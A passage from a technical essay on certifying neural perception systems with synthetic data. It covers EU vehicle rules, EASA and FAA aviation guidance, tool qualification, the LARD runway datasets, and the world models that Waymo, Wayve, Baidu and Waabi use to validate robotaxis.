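There is a good case for this approach. Even if a generator covers all of 3,000 independent photographs, the manufacturer has learned little about conditions that occur less than once in 1,000 images. More testing helps, but only a fleet in regular service encounters rare conditions in large numbers. An authority that required certainty before sale could never approve any system, even one safer than human drivers.

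The EU also limits how many people face the remaining risk. Under its small-series scheme, a manufacturer can register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers only for automated valet parking, where vehicles may travel at no more than 30 km/h. It left the rules on the credibility of simulation unchanged.

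This defence works only if monitoring can detect a false assumption before it causes much harm, and counting collisions is a slow way to do that. Suppose a safety case allows one reportable collision per 10 million kilometres. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles that each drive 50,000 kilometres a year would then have about two collisions in its first three months. If the true rate were twice as high, it would have about four. But a fleet that met its claim would also have four or more about one time in eight, so the authority could not yet tell the two rates apart.

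A coverage indicator like the one for the taxiing fleet could give a much earlier warning. If each shuttle saved one frame per day and 1% of those frames were uncovered, this larger fleet would reach the same threshold of eight uncovered frames in about half a day.

The EU's list of reportable events includes newly identified safety-relevant scenarios, but not uncovered images. An authority can also request the data behind a manufacturer's reports. An authority that accepts a generator as approval evidence could therefore ask for the coverage indicator in the annual report to help show whether the assessment before sale still holds.

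## Aviation certification, synthetic data and tool qualification

Aviation authorities set the required level of safety in advance, whereas the road-vehicle rules largely leave manufacturers to argue for their own. Engineers list a system's failure conditions, such as a landing system guiding an aircraft to a point beside the runway without warning the crew, and rank each one by the severity of its effect. The rank determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously the developer must work.

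### Severity, probability and rigour

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and its American counterpart, the FAA, use the same scale for large aeroplanes. The limits below come from EASA's guidance on its rule CS 25.1309 and from the FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (2024).

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
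| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

The FAA has accepted less strict figures for small aeroplanes, down to one catastrophic failure in a million hours for the lightest single-engine class.

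The probability limits suit failures that occur at a measurable rate, such as a broken sensor. Nobody can calculate the probability that a program contains a design error, so the authorities instead require more reviews, tests and independent checking at higher assurance levels. Neural networks fit this approach poorly because their behaviour comes from data, not from written requirements that a reviewer could trace to lines of code.

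Testing cannot fill the gap at the strictest level. Suppose a landing network estimates the aircraft's position once a second and any bad estimate could be catastrophic. At 3,600 estimates an hour, at most one in 3.6 trillion may be bad. To show this through a generator's coverage, a team would need about 11 trillion independent photographs, and the generator would have to cover every one.

EASA and the FAA also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. Developers therefore normally combine a perception network with other equipment instead of expecting the network alone to achieve a one-in-a-billion failure probability. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies one such protection for neural networks and notes that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a very large input space.

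The value of this protection depends on whether the monitor and the network fail independently. Suppose the network gives a dangerously wrong position once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor that compares it with satellite positioning misses one such error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an undetected error occurs once in 10 million hours, the limit for a hazardous failure. Now suppose the monitor uses a second camera instead, and 10% of the network's errors come from low sun that dazzles both cameras. Undetected errors then occur about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

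The same architecture makes the requirement on a generator less strict, but still hard to meet. To support a rate of one error in 10,000 hours by coverage alone, the team would need about 30,000 independent hours of operation with every frame covered.

### Learning assurance

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which sets out what EASA expects to ask of applicants until formal rules exist. The paper covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). EASA partially applied its guidance to several examples, including a visual landing guidance system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing.

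The central idea in EASA's approach is learning assurance. Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for the steps specific to machine learning, which makes a W. The developer sets requirements for the data, collects and checks it, then trains and verifies the network. Finally, the developer converts the trained network into the version that will run on the aircraft and verifies that version too.

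#### The operational domain

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its learned part. The ODD can include camera properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. It can also be narrower than the system's domain, for example by excluding some of the weather in which the aircraft may fly.

For a generator, this means an applicant would have to say which values of brightness or blur each latent range represents, which the original taxiing proof does not allow. EASA also asks applicants to send derived requirements, meaning those they cannot trace to a higher-level requirement, to the team responsible for the system's safety assessment. A decision to narrow the latent range because some images looked wrong would probably be a derived requirement. If so, the safety team would learn that the proof leaves out some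 images the generator can produce.

#### Complete and representative data

Data are complete if they cover every part of the ODD, and representative if they follow the distribution that the system will meet in service. One way to check completeness is to divide each operating parameter into intervals, which splits the ODD into boxes (hypercubes), and count the data points in each box. EASA acknowledges that completeness requires case-by-case expert judgement, and that nobody can codify every background in an image. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls providing evidence of completeness a significant engineering hurdle when the ODD has many dimensions.

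Another method uses a function that estimates the probability that a dataset belongs to the expected distribution. An applicant could use it to reject unrealistic generated images, but not to find images that are missing from the dataset.

#### Synthetic data

EASA allows applicants to fill gaps in their data with synthetic data from models, digital twins or virtual sensors. But it says the test set should "ideally" consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It also lists errors that arise when all the data come from one source, or when the camera used in design differs from the one in service.

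The one exception is that the test set for a surrogate model, a network that imitates a slower and more accurate model, may consist entirely of data from that accurate model. This makes sense when the accurate model is the standard the network has to meet. A perception network has to be correct about the real runway, so agreement with a simulator would not be enough, though an applicant might try to use the exception for a runway generator because it imitates a flight simulator.

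#### Generalisation

EASA asks for a measurable limit on how much worse a network may perform in service than in development. One such limit comes from statistical learning theory. If *n* is the number of training images, *d* is a measure of the network family's complexity (its VC dimension) and *δ* is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong, then

> gap < √( (*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n* ).

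With *d* at one million, ten million images and *δ* at 5%, the limit is 0.55, so a network that errs on 1% of its training images might err on as many as 56% of images in service. EASA recognises that such limits are often too loose for large networks and suggests calculating one from a large test set instead, which does not depend on the network's complexity. About 15,000 independent test images give a limit of one percentage point, as in the earlier work on perception contracts.

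If a generator produced the test images, the limit applies only to generated images. EASA also warns that improving a network after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new one.

#### Formal methods

EASA considers formal methods a promising way to show that a network is robust in adverse conditions, but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations, such as proofs about small changes to one input.

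The taxiing proof covers every state on the runway, but an applicant who presented it to EASA would also have to support a claim about the image generator. A local proof around a real photograph does not require that claim.

### The ForMuLA project

EASA and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, studied where in the design process formal methods could help with machine learning, especially neural networks, and published the results in *IPC Project ForMuLA*. According to slides by Cofer (2023), the project proposed formal methods as a means of compliance for several certification objectives and tried them on a network that estimates a component's remaining useful life.

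Such a network takes as input a table of sensor measurements taken over time. Collins also submitted networks for this task to the 2022 neural network verification competition, with three kinds of property. Robustness properties limit how far the estimate may move when some sensor readings change by a given percentage. Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in the right direction as signs of wear increase. The third kind requires the estimate to be within a given range whenever the inputs are within certain ranges.

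The robustness and monotonicity properties are local, meaning each applies only near one recorded input. Proofs around 1,000 recordings therefore do not cover a component that wears in a way unlike any of them. The third kind of property can cover a wider region, but it becomes harder to prove as the ranges grow.

All three can be written down because an engineer can give a sensible range for a vibration reading, which no one can do for the pixels of a runway image. ForMuLA supports using verification tools in certification, but its example therefore did not require showing that a learned model of the inputs was adequate. An applicant could not cite it as a precedent for the taxiing proof's assumption about images.

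### Synthetic runways and real landings

Vision-based landing raises that question. The aircraft finds the runway in a camera image and works out its position from the runway's shape. Real images with accurate labels are scarce, so *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides an open dataset made mostly of synthetic images.

The 14,433 training images show 32 runways at 16 airports. They come from Google Earth Studio, which drapes satellite pictures over a terrain model, so the generator is a conventional renderer, not a learned one. The test set contains 2,221 synthetic images from 40 airports and about 100 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. One task the team defined is to train a detector on synthetic images and test it on real footage of the same runways.

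Ducoffe and colleagues printed a real frame beside a synthetic replica and noted that the runway's surroundings were very similar. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) makes the same comparison and reaches the same conclusion. Detectors show a larger difference between real and synthetic images than the eye does.

YOLO-RWY, a runway detector published in 2024, was trained on LARD's synthetic images and evaluated on three test sets from a later release of the dataset. Average precision, the metric used, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more runways and fits its boxes more tightly. YOLO-RWY scored 0.760 on synthetic images. Its score was about 20% lower on ordinary real footage (0.611) and 46% lower on difficult real footage (0.413).

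Not all of that fall is due to the generator. The three sets also differ in runways, cameras and distances, and the difficult footage includes conditions absent from the synthetic images. To isolate the generator's effect, a team would need to compare a real frame with a synthetic one showing the view from the same position.

LARD's real footage cannot provide such pairs, because the videos came from YouTube with no record of the aircraft's position or the camera's settings. The footage can be used to measure how often a detector errs on real images, but not to test coverage. There would also be too few frames. Even if the original 100 or so were independent and all covered, the share of uncovered images could be almost 3%.

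#### Five generators for the same runways

Three years later, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) compared five generators in *LARD 2.0*. They rendered the same landing approaches with three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator), then trained a detector on each source and tested each detector on all five.

The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on every other source. The detector trained on Google Earth transferred best, and one trained on all five sources had the best average score. These results don't measure the gap between any of these sources and a real camera. But if a network can learn features peculiar to X-Plane, an assessor has more reason to doubt a certificate that relied on X-Plane for its only "real" images, as the taxiing proof did.

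The comparison also exposed a problem with state faithfulness. The same coordinates did not always appear in the same position in each source, because the satellite pictures and terrain heights were slightly misaligned. An error of a few metres at a runway corner was enough to make a label unusable, so Bougacha and colleagues had to measure the corners separately for every source. For a taxiing network that must be accurate to within 1.5 metres, an uncorrected error of this size would invalidate the evidence even if every image looked perfect.

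These offsets also made the boundary of the ODD imprecise, since an aircraft near the edge of the permitted approach cone could be inside the cone in one source and outside it in another. The team therefore added a band of "extended ODD" around the cone. The test set had 8,178 runways in this band. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD found 4,632 of them, while one also trained on runways in the band found 7,808. An applicant should include such a band in coverage tests too, since a real aircraft will sometimes be just outside its intended approach.

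Quality control can also introduce gaps in coverage. The team planned about 30,000 images for each source but kept about 110,000 in total, discarding roughly a quarter. In some discarded images the camera was inside a hillside, and in others the runway was very uneven or had missing markings. Removing them was sensible, but airports in hilly terrain may be under-represented as a result. An applicant should report which conditions the discarded images came from.

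Even this dataset is sparse by EASA's box-counting method. Six numbers describe the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway, and dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives a million boxes. With about 980 runways and 30 views of each, the dataset has at most about 29,400 distinct views, enough to fill about 3% of the boxes. Rendering each view from five sources adds variety in appearance but doesn't fill any more boxes.

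### The rules in late 2026

EASA's Concept Paper is guidance, and the binding rules are still in preparation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it says proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

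The proposal's stated aim is the safe use of AI in aviation. It is unclear whether the proposal would apply to the generator that a certificate relies on, because that generator is used only in the laboratory.

A taxiing or landing system that acts without human supervision would be Level 3, which Issue 2 does not cover. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning. The consultation ended on 12 August.

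Industry is writing a standard to go with these rules, which will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE, a European standards body, calls it ED-324, and SAE, its American partner, calls it ARP6983. In August 2025, Jahn (2025) presented slides from the joint committee that gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG 114* page now gives 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) recorded that the document was still a draft on 2 October.

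The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It sets out principles and planned work but gives no accepted method for certifying a perception network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from August 2026, still describes both the FAA's and EASA's documents as initial guidance. The FAA also belonged to the group that helped EASA develop NPA 2025-07, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

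### Qualifying tools and justifying proofs

Aviation's rules for software that helps engineers build or check an aircraft's software date from 2011, three years before the first GAN. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires a developer to qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output. DO-330 describes how to qualify a tool. Tools are assigned one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), with TQL-1 the most demanding. The level depends on what harm a fault in the tool could do and on the assurance level of the aircraft's software.

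| What a fault in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the developer also uses the result to skip other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

To qualify a tool, the developer specifies what the tool must do in its intended use and shows that it does so. The qualification applies to that use, and the developer must reconsider it when the tool changes.

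EASA (2026) applied the same principle to AI-based tools in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, lets a developer replace some reviews and tests with mathematical proof. The developer must use a notation with an exact meaning and justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis.

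These demands apply to different parts of a conditional certificate. The verification tool has to be sound, which an assessor can check by examining its mathematics and code. The continuous-time version of the taxiing proof would have trouble here, because its checks failed to finish for about 80% of the cells. The certificate also assumes that every real image lies close enough to a generated one, and DO-333 would require a justification for that assumption even if the tool were sound.

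### Tool, data source or specification?

Neither EASA nor the FAA has ruled on how to classify an image generator used to support certification. That classification would determine who examines the generator, against what requirement and how thoroughly.

The case for treating the generator as a tool is that it is software used in the laboratory to check other software. It could cause a proof to miss an error, so it would probably need TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the developer used the proof to skip other checks on level A or B software. Developers know the tool qualification process, which would provide version control and repeatable results.

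It would also give the generator the lightest scrutiny available, even though the most serious claim depended on it. Qualification shows that a tool meets its stated requirements, but a generator's requirements could be too weak. For example, a generator that has never learned to draw wet tarmac could still meet requirements to run without faults and always produce the same image from the same inputs. The requirements would have to include a coverage limit at the distance *e* used in the proof, and the qualification evidence would have to include real photographs.

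EASA's exemption for verified outputs is of little help when a proof relies on an image generator, because the proof covers infinitely many generated images and nobody can check them all against reality. If engineers instead use the generator to find failures, they can check each reported failure by photographing the same scene.

Treating the generator as a data source would make it subject to EASA's requirements on data origin, accuracy, completeness and representativeness. These requirements suit a generator that produces training or test images, though EASA's preference for real test data would limit how far an applicant could rely on it. They are less suited to a proof, because the verification tool uses the generator's weights directly and there is no generated dataset to inspect. The requirements would still apply to the photographs used to train the generator and measure its coverage.

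The strongest argument is for treating the generator as part of the specification. The certificate states that the network behaves acceptably on every image the generator can produce, so changing the generator's weights or latent range changes what the verification tool proves. A developer can replace one correct verification tool with another without changing the theorem, but if they retrain the generator, the old theorem covers only the previous generator's images.

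On this view, the generator would need the same assurance level as the claim it supports. Developers would have to verify that the software runs properly and also validate the generator, which in aviation means showing that a requirement is correct and complete for the real aircraft. They would also have to send every change in the latent range to the system safety team.

One objection is that people should be able to read a specification. EASA expects experts to review the parameters of the ODD, and no expert can find a missing shadow by reading several thousand weights. This is a sound objection to relying on the generator, but not to this classification. An applicant can partly answer it by writing the requirement in observable terms, such as dry tarmac with the sun at least 20 degrees above the horizon, and treating the generator as a formal model of that requirement. Experts can then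 review the wording, and the applicant can use held-out photographs to test whether the model fits it.

| Classification | What the applicant must show | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The generator meets its stated requirements in its intended use | A missing condition, if the requirements do not mention coverage |
| Data source | The images are accurate, complete and representative | Images that the proof uses but no reviewer sees |
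| Part of the specification | The generator is a correct and complete model of the permitted conditions | Conditions absent from the photographs used for validation |

These classifications can apply together. For one certificate, an authority could ask the developer to qualify the verification tool and the software that runs the generator, apply data requirements to the photographs, and validate the generator as part of the specification. A generator that only supplied extra training images would not need that validation.

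An authority might also choose a new category. Outside aviation, ISO 22440, a draft international standard on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems.

In the meantime, an applicant can raise the question with EASA for a single aircraft project. EASA may refer to its Concept Paper in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how a project will deal with a certification issue. The applicant should raise the question before collecting photographs, because the classification affects how many are needed, how independent they must be and whether anyone has to record the aircraft's true position.

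## Neural world models as safety evidence for robotaxis

Aviation authorities have yet to classify an image generator used in certification, but robotaxi developers already test their software with far larger ones. These generators, called neural world models, produce everything a vehicle's cameras would record during a drive. Some also generate lidar data, which are distance measurements made with laser pulses. The generated scene responds to what the tested vehicle does.

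### From recordings to a world that reacts

For more than a decade, developers tested new software by replaying recorded drives. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) explains that the other cars in a recording can't react to the new software. If the software changes lanes one second earlier than the original car did, drivers on a real road would adjust, but the recorded cars keep to their old paths. From then on, the test no longer shows what would have happened.

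A world model runs in a loop with the driving software. The model generates sensor data for the current moment, and the software responds by steering, accelerating or braking. The model then uses those commands and what has happened so far to generate the next moment. In an example from 机器之心's *AI开始教AI开车* (2026), a Chinese account of Baidu's model, a neighbouring car merges if the tested car takes an elevated road, but may stop and wait if the tested car stays on the street below.

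Katz and colleagues calculated their aircraft's motion with known equations and used the generator only for the images. A world model generates both the images and the behaviour of other road users, so a safety case that relies on a world model needs evidence about both.

### Four developers and their published evidence

Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so Waymo can generate scenes that its own cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. After further training, the model also produces lidar data to match the camera images. Engineers can set the car's driving actions, rearrange the road and its users, or describe the weather and time of day in words. They can use the model, for example, to find out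 whether a car that gave way could safely have driven on.

Wayve's latest model, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that Wayve designed it to evaluate end-to-end driving systems, which learn to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. Engineers can use it to create dangerous variations of a scene, change the scene's appearance or adapt it to another vehicle's cameras. According to Wayve, early studies showed that simulated tests closely match real driving, and the share of synthetic tests rejected fell fivefold. The rejection rate measures how many synthetic tests are usable, but a usable test can still give the wrong answer.

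Baidu unveiled Apollo World on 3 November 2026 and already uses it to test and validate its Apollo Go robotaxis. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports that the model learned from more than a billion frames, generates camera and lidar data, and can simulate complete trips. *Baidu Unveils Apollo World* (Sia, 2026) lists five criteria that Baidu proposed for judging world models. They include physical accuracy, which covers whether skills learned in simulation transfer to the road, and persistence, which means that objects and details don't drift as the simulation continues. An assessor would want to know how Apollo World performs on both, but neither article reports any scores for it.

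Baidu's existing road tests show why it wants simulation. Each new version of the software needs more than 700,000 kilometres of driving on average, and according to Gasgoo it must complete them with a safety operator on board and without a dangerous situation before it carries passengers. If those kilometres are representative and dangerous situations occur independently, we can be 95% confident that there is no more than about one per 230,000 kilometres. At one per 230,000 kilometres, Apollo Go's fleet would have had about 1,000 dangerous situations in the more than 240 million kilometres it has driven without anyone at the wheel.

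Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres a day, according to Sia, so it could cover the distance of the road test in a week. The simulated kilometres are useful evidence only if the software drives in the simulation as it would on the road.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has published a score of 99.7% for this agreement in its simulator, Waabi World (Urtasun, 2025, *Simulator realism*). Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder, describes Waabi World as a neural simulator that represents road users, sensors and other parts of a scene explicitly. This makes errors easier to trace than in a model that generates sensor data as a single black box.

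| Model | Output | Public evidence of agreement with real driving | What an assessor would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | Camera and lidar data | A statement about internal benchmarks | The benchmarks and their results |
| GAIA-3 | Video | A statement that results closely match | The measure, the number of tests and the conditions |
| Apollo World | Camera and lidar data | Criteria for a good world model | Scores on those criteria |
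| Waabi World | Camera, radar and lidar data | A score of 99.7% in paired tests | The number of pairs, how Waabi chose them and the worst results |

Waymo's statement comes from Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waymo also told Axios that its cars had a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers over 127 million miles. That is much stronger evidence about the cars than any simulation, but it doesn't show whether the world model would reveal a fault in the next software version.

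An authority could not fill the gaps in the table with an existing benchmark. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that none gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. Under UN Regulation 185, a manufacturer that submitted results from one of these models would itself have to document the model's limitations, and could use ISO/PAS 34506 to organise the evidence.

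### Paired tests

Waabi's score comes from paired testing, in which engineers recreate a real drive in simulation and compare what the vehicle does in each. They start by building a digital twin of the drive, a reconstruction that includes the other vehicles, their movements, the weather, the light and the road surface. The twin sets up the opening moments of the simulation. The same version of the driving software then takes over and drives for some tens of seconds, while the simulated traffic reacts to it. This gives two paths for the same vehicle, one real and one simulated, and

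> realism score = (1 − average relative distance between the two paths) × 100.

Comparing individual drives is more informative than comparing totals. Urtasun gives the example of a truck that brakes hard equally often on the road and in simulation. On the road, it might be braking for scraps of tyre, while in simulation it brakes for pedestrians who aren't there. Engineers who trusted the simulator because the totals matched would try to fix the wrong fault.

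A score of 99.7% corresponds to an average relative distance of 0.3%, but Urtasun does not say what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a simulated truck that covers 500 metres in 20 seconds would be 1.5 metres from the real truck's position on average. An error of that size hardly matters along the direction of travel on an empty road, but a sideways error would put the truck partly in the next lane. A truck 2.6 metres wide has about half a metre to spare on each side of a typical American lane.

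A high average could also include a few bad failures. If 97% of the simulated paths matched perfectly and the other 3% were off by 10%, the score would still be 99.7%. The five examples Waabi published, which scored from 99.0% to 99.8%, show lane changes, merging traffic and an exit ramp, but no emergency. The overall result, which Urtasun calls "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving, is good evidence for scenes like those tested. An assessor would need the results for each type of scene to know how widely it applies.

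Paired testing can also evaluate a black-box world model, but it needs a real drive to recreate, and Waymo's most striking scenes have no real counterpart. A developer could show that its model is accurate in ordinary rain and argue that it is therefore likely to be accurate in a flood, but that argument would need its own support.

The results also apply only to the software version used in the paired tests. A new version might react to details that the old one ignored, such as road texture, and so drive differently in simulation than on the road even if the old version did not. The developer must therefore either repeat some of the real drives with the new version or justify carrying over the old results. Measuring coverage by pixel distance avoids this problem.

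### Correcting simulated results with real ones

A developer may have a hundred paired runs and thousands that exist only in simulation. Treating them all as real would carry the simulator's errors into the estimate, while using only the real runs would waste most of the data. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at NVIDIA for combining the two kinds of run.

Let *F* be a measurement from a real run, such as the smallest gap between the tested car and another vehicle. Let *G* be the same measurement from a simulated run. The developer has *n* paired runs, with both *F* and *G*, and *k* further simulated runs with only *G*. Then

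> corrected average = average *F* in the pairs − *β* × (average *G* in the pairs − average *G* in the other simulated runs).

The term in brackets shows whether the paired scenes happened to be easier or harder than the rest. The factor *β* determines how much the estimate should change as a result. Its best value is

> *β* = *k*/(*k* + *n*) × covariance of *F* and *G* / variance of *G*.

Suppose there are 100 pairs and 900 other simulated runs. The average gap in the pairs is 2.50 metres on the road and 2.80 metres in simulation, so the simulator is too optimistic by 0.30 metres. In the other simulated runs, the average gap is 2.60 metres. If real and simulated gaps both have a standard deviation of 1 metre and a correlation of 0.9, *β* is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The corrected average is

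> 2.50 − 0.81 × (2.80 − 2.60) = 2.34 metres.

The correction lowers the estimate because the 100 paired scenes were easier than usual. The simulator's optimistic bias does not affect the result because it raises both averages in the brackets equally.

The estimate is also more precise. With *ρ* for the correlation,

> variance of the corrected average = (variance of *F* / *n*) × (1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)).

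In the example, the 95% margin of error falls from about 0.20 metres to 0.10. Without simulation, the developer would need about 370 real runs to get the same precision. If the correlation were only 0.3, the margin would be 0.19 metres, so the simulated runs would add almost no precision.

Luo and colleagues applied the method to real driving at intersections, using 138 pairs of real and simulated runs and 781 other simulated runs. It reduced the variance of the estimated distance to the nearest vehicle by 82.9%. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken 807 real runs. In another experiment, they measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands. The correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. A poor simulator therefore does little harm with this method, but it could badly mislead a developer who counted simulated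 runs as real.

The driving result came from a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, where the correlation was above 0.9. A model that invents scenes may not do as well. The method also requires the pairs and the other simulated runs to represent the same mix of driving. Apollo World selects "high-value" scenarios, so a developer would have to adjust for that selection before estimating how an ordinary trip would go.

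#### Rare crashes

Luo and colleagues warn that their method estimates averages and may miss rare but serious failures. The difficulty is easiest to see with crashes. In any set of scenes,

> real crash rate ≤ simulated crash rate + rate of real crashes that the simulation misses.

Suppose a million simulated drives include ten crashes, a rate of 0.001%. The developer also has 300 independent paired drives, with no real crash in any of them. Those pairs can only put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of missed crashes, so the upper bound on the total crash rate is also about 1%. The 300 real drives would have given the same bound without a simulator.

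Sim2Val's formula would not help with these data. Every real drive has a crash count of zero, so the estimated variance is also zero, and the formula would return a crash rate of zero with no uncertainty. A developer can use the method for measurements that vary from drive to drive, such as gaps and braking distances, but would then need a further argument connecting those measurements to crashes to support a claim about crashes.

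### Why the runway proof does not carry over

The runway network has four inputs, and the most precise proof by Cai and colleagues still took 3,955 hours of computing. A world model has far more inputs. If a scene depended on only 100 variables, splitting each one's range in half would give about 10<sup>30</sup> boxes to check. The methods used for the runway cannot check that many, so a developer has to rely on samples of simulated drives. The results are statistical, and even a million successful drives don't rule out a failure in a scene that wasn't sampled.

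A world model also generates each frame from its own earlier output, so an error can persist. In the runway analysis, an inaccurate image can make the controller steer wrongly, but the generator doesn't use that image to produce the next one. In a world model, a car that appears slightly too close in one frame may still be too close in the next, and the tested vehicle may brake for it.

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by *a* and adds a new error *d*. After *t* steps,

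> error = *d* × (*a*<sup>*t*</sup> − 1) / (*a* − 1).

At ten steps a second, with 1 centimetre of new error per step and *a* = 1.02, the total error is 0.85 metres after 5 seconds, 3.1 metres after 10 and 26 metres after 20. *a* can be less than 1 if the driving software tends to correct deviations, as it does when it keeps to the centre of a lane. With *a* = 0.98, the total error never exceeds half a metre.

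Which of these happens may depend on the scene, so an assessor should ask how the gap between real and simulated paths changes with time. A good result over 20 seconds is weak evidence about a 20-minute trip. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations and has built a more efficient version of its model for them. Baidu's persistence criterion addresses the same problem, which is especially important for Apollo World because it simulates complete trips.

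### Shared blind spots

A world model may have been trained on the same drives as the software it tests, which could make it less likely to reveal something the developer overlooked. Philip Koopman described the problem to Axios: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the American road safety agency, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models is "the ultimate in hubris".

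Developers share data between world models and the driving software they test. Baidu uses Apollo Go's driving data for Apollo World and feeds the test results back into the vehicle's software. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that can generate scenes from the internal features of a proprietary driving model. If a driving model has no feature for shallow water, scenes generated from its features may leave the water out, and software with the same weakness would then pass the test.

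A world model can cover most driving conditions and still lack most of the ones that the driving software handles badly. Suppose a fleet will meet 1,000 unusual conditions and its software handles 20 of them badly. If the world model lacks a random 10% of the conditions, testing with it would miss about two of the 20. If the world model and the software learned from the same footage, the missing 10% might instead include 16 of the 20. Testing would then miss all 16, although the world model's overall coverage would still be 90%.

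Waymo's world model builds on Genie 3, which learned from videos that did not come from Waymo's fleet, so its camera images depend less on what the fleet has recorded. Ordinary video contains no lidar measurements, however, so the model has to extrapolate from Waymo's sensor data to objects and surfaces those sensors have rarely recorded. Still water, for example, can reflect laser pulses away from the sensor and leave gaps in the data. A model trained on few examples of floods might fill those gaps with smooth road.

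Developers could test for shared blind spots by withholding all footage of one city or one kind of weather from both the world model and the driving software. They would then simulate real drives from the withheld set and check whether the software makes the same mistakes in simulation as it made on the road. Waymo's model can turn dashcam videos into simulations with lidar, which would add conditions the fleet has not encountered. Developers would still need to check the generated lidar against a real sensor.

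### The Waymo recalls of May and June 2026

Waymo recalled its robotaxis twice in less than two months over conditions that human drivers meet regularly. According to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles in May because some could not avoid standing water on the road. In late June, it recalled 3,871 vehicles because some might fail to recognise a closed construction zone on a freeway, or wrongly prioritise avoiding another hazard, and then enter the zone and continue at high speed.

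DoNews cautions against attributing these incidents to a defect in the world model, and it reports nothing that connects them to one. However, Waymo had published a generated scene of a flooded residential street three months before the May recall. The scene shows that its model can generate a flood, but not whether Waymo had tested the recalled software on flooded roads, whether the software passed, or whether the generated water affected the sensors as real water does.

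If nobody ran the test, Waymo would need a better list of scenarios. If the software passed in simulation and failed on the road, the simulation would need correcting. DoNews also points out that the construction-zone recall combines two faults. Failing to recognise a closure is a perception error, while recognising it but prioritising another hazard is a planning error. More accurate images might expose the perception error, but exposing the planning error also requires realistic traffic and a realistic choice between hazards.

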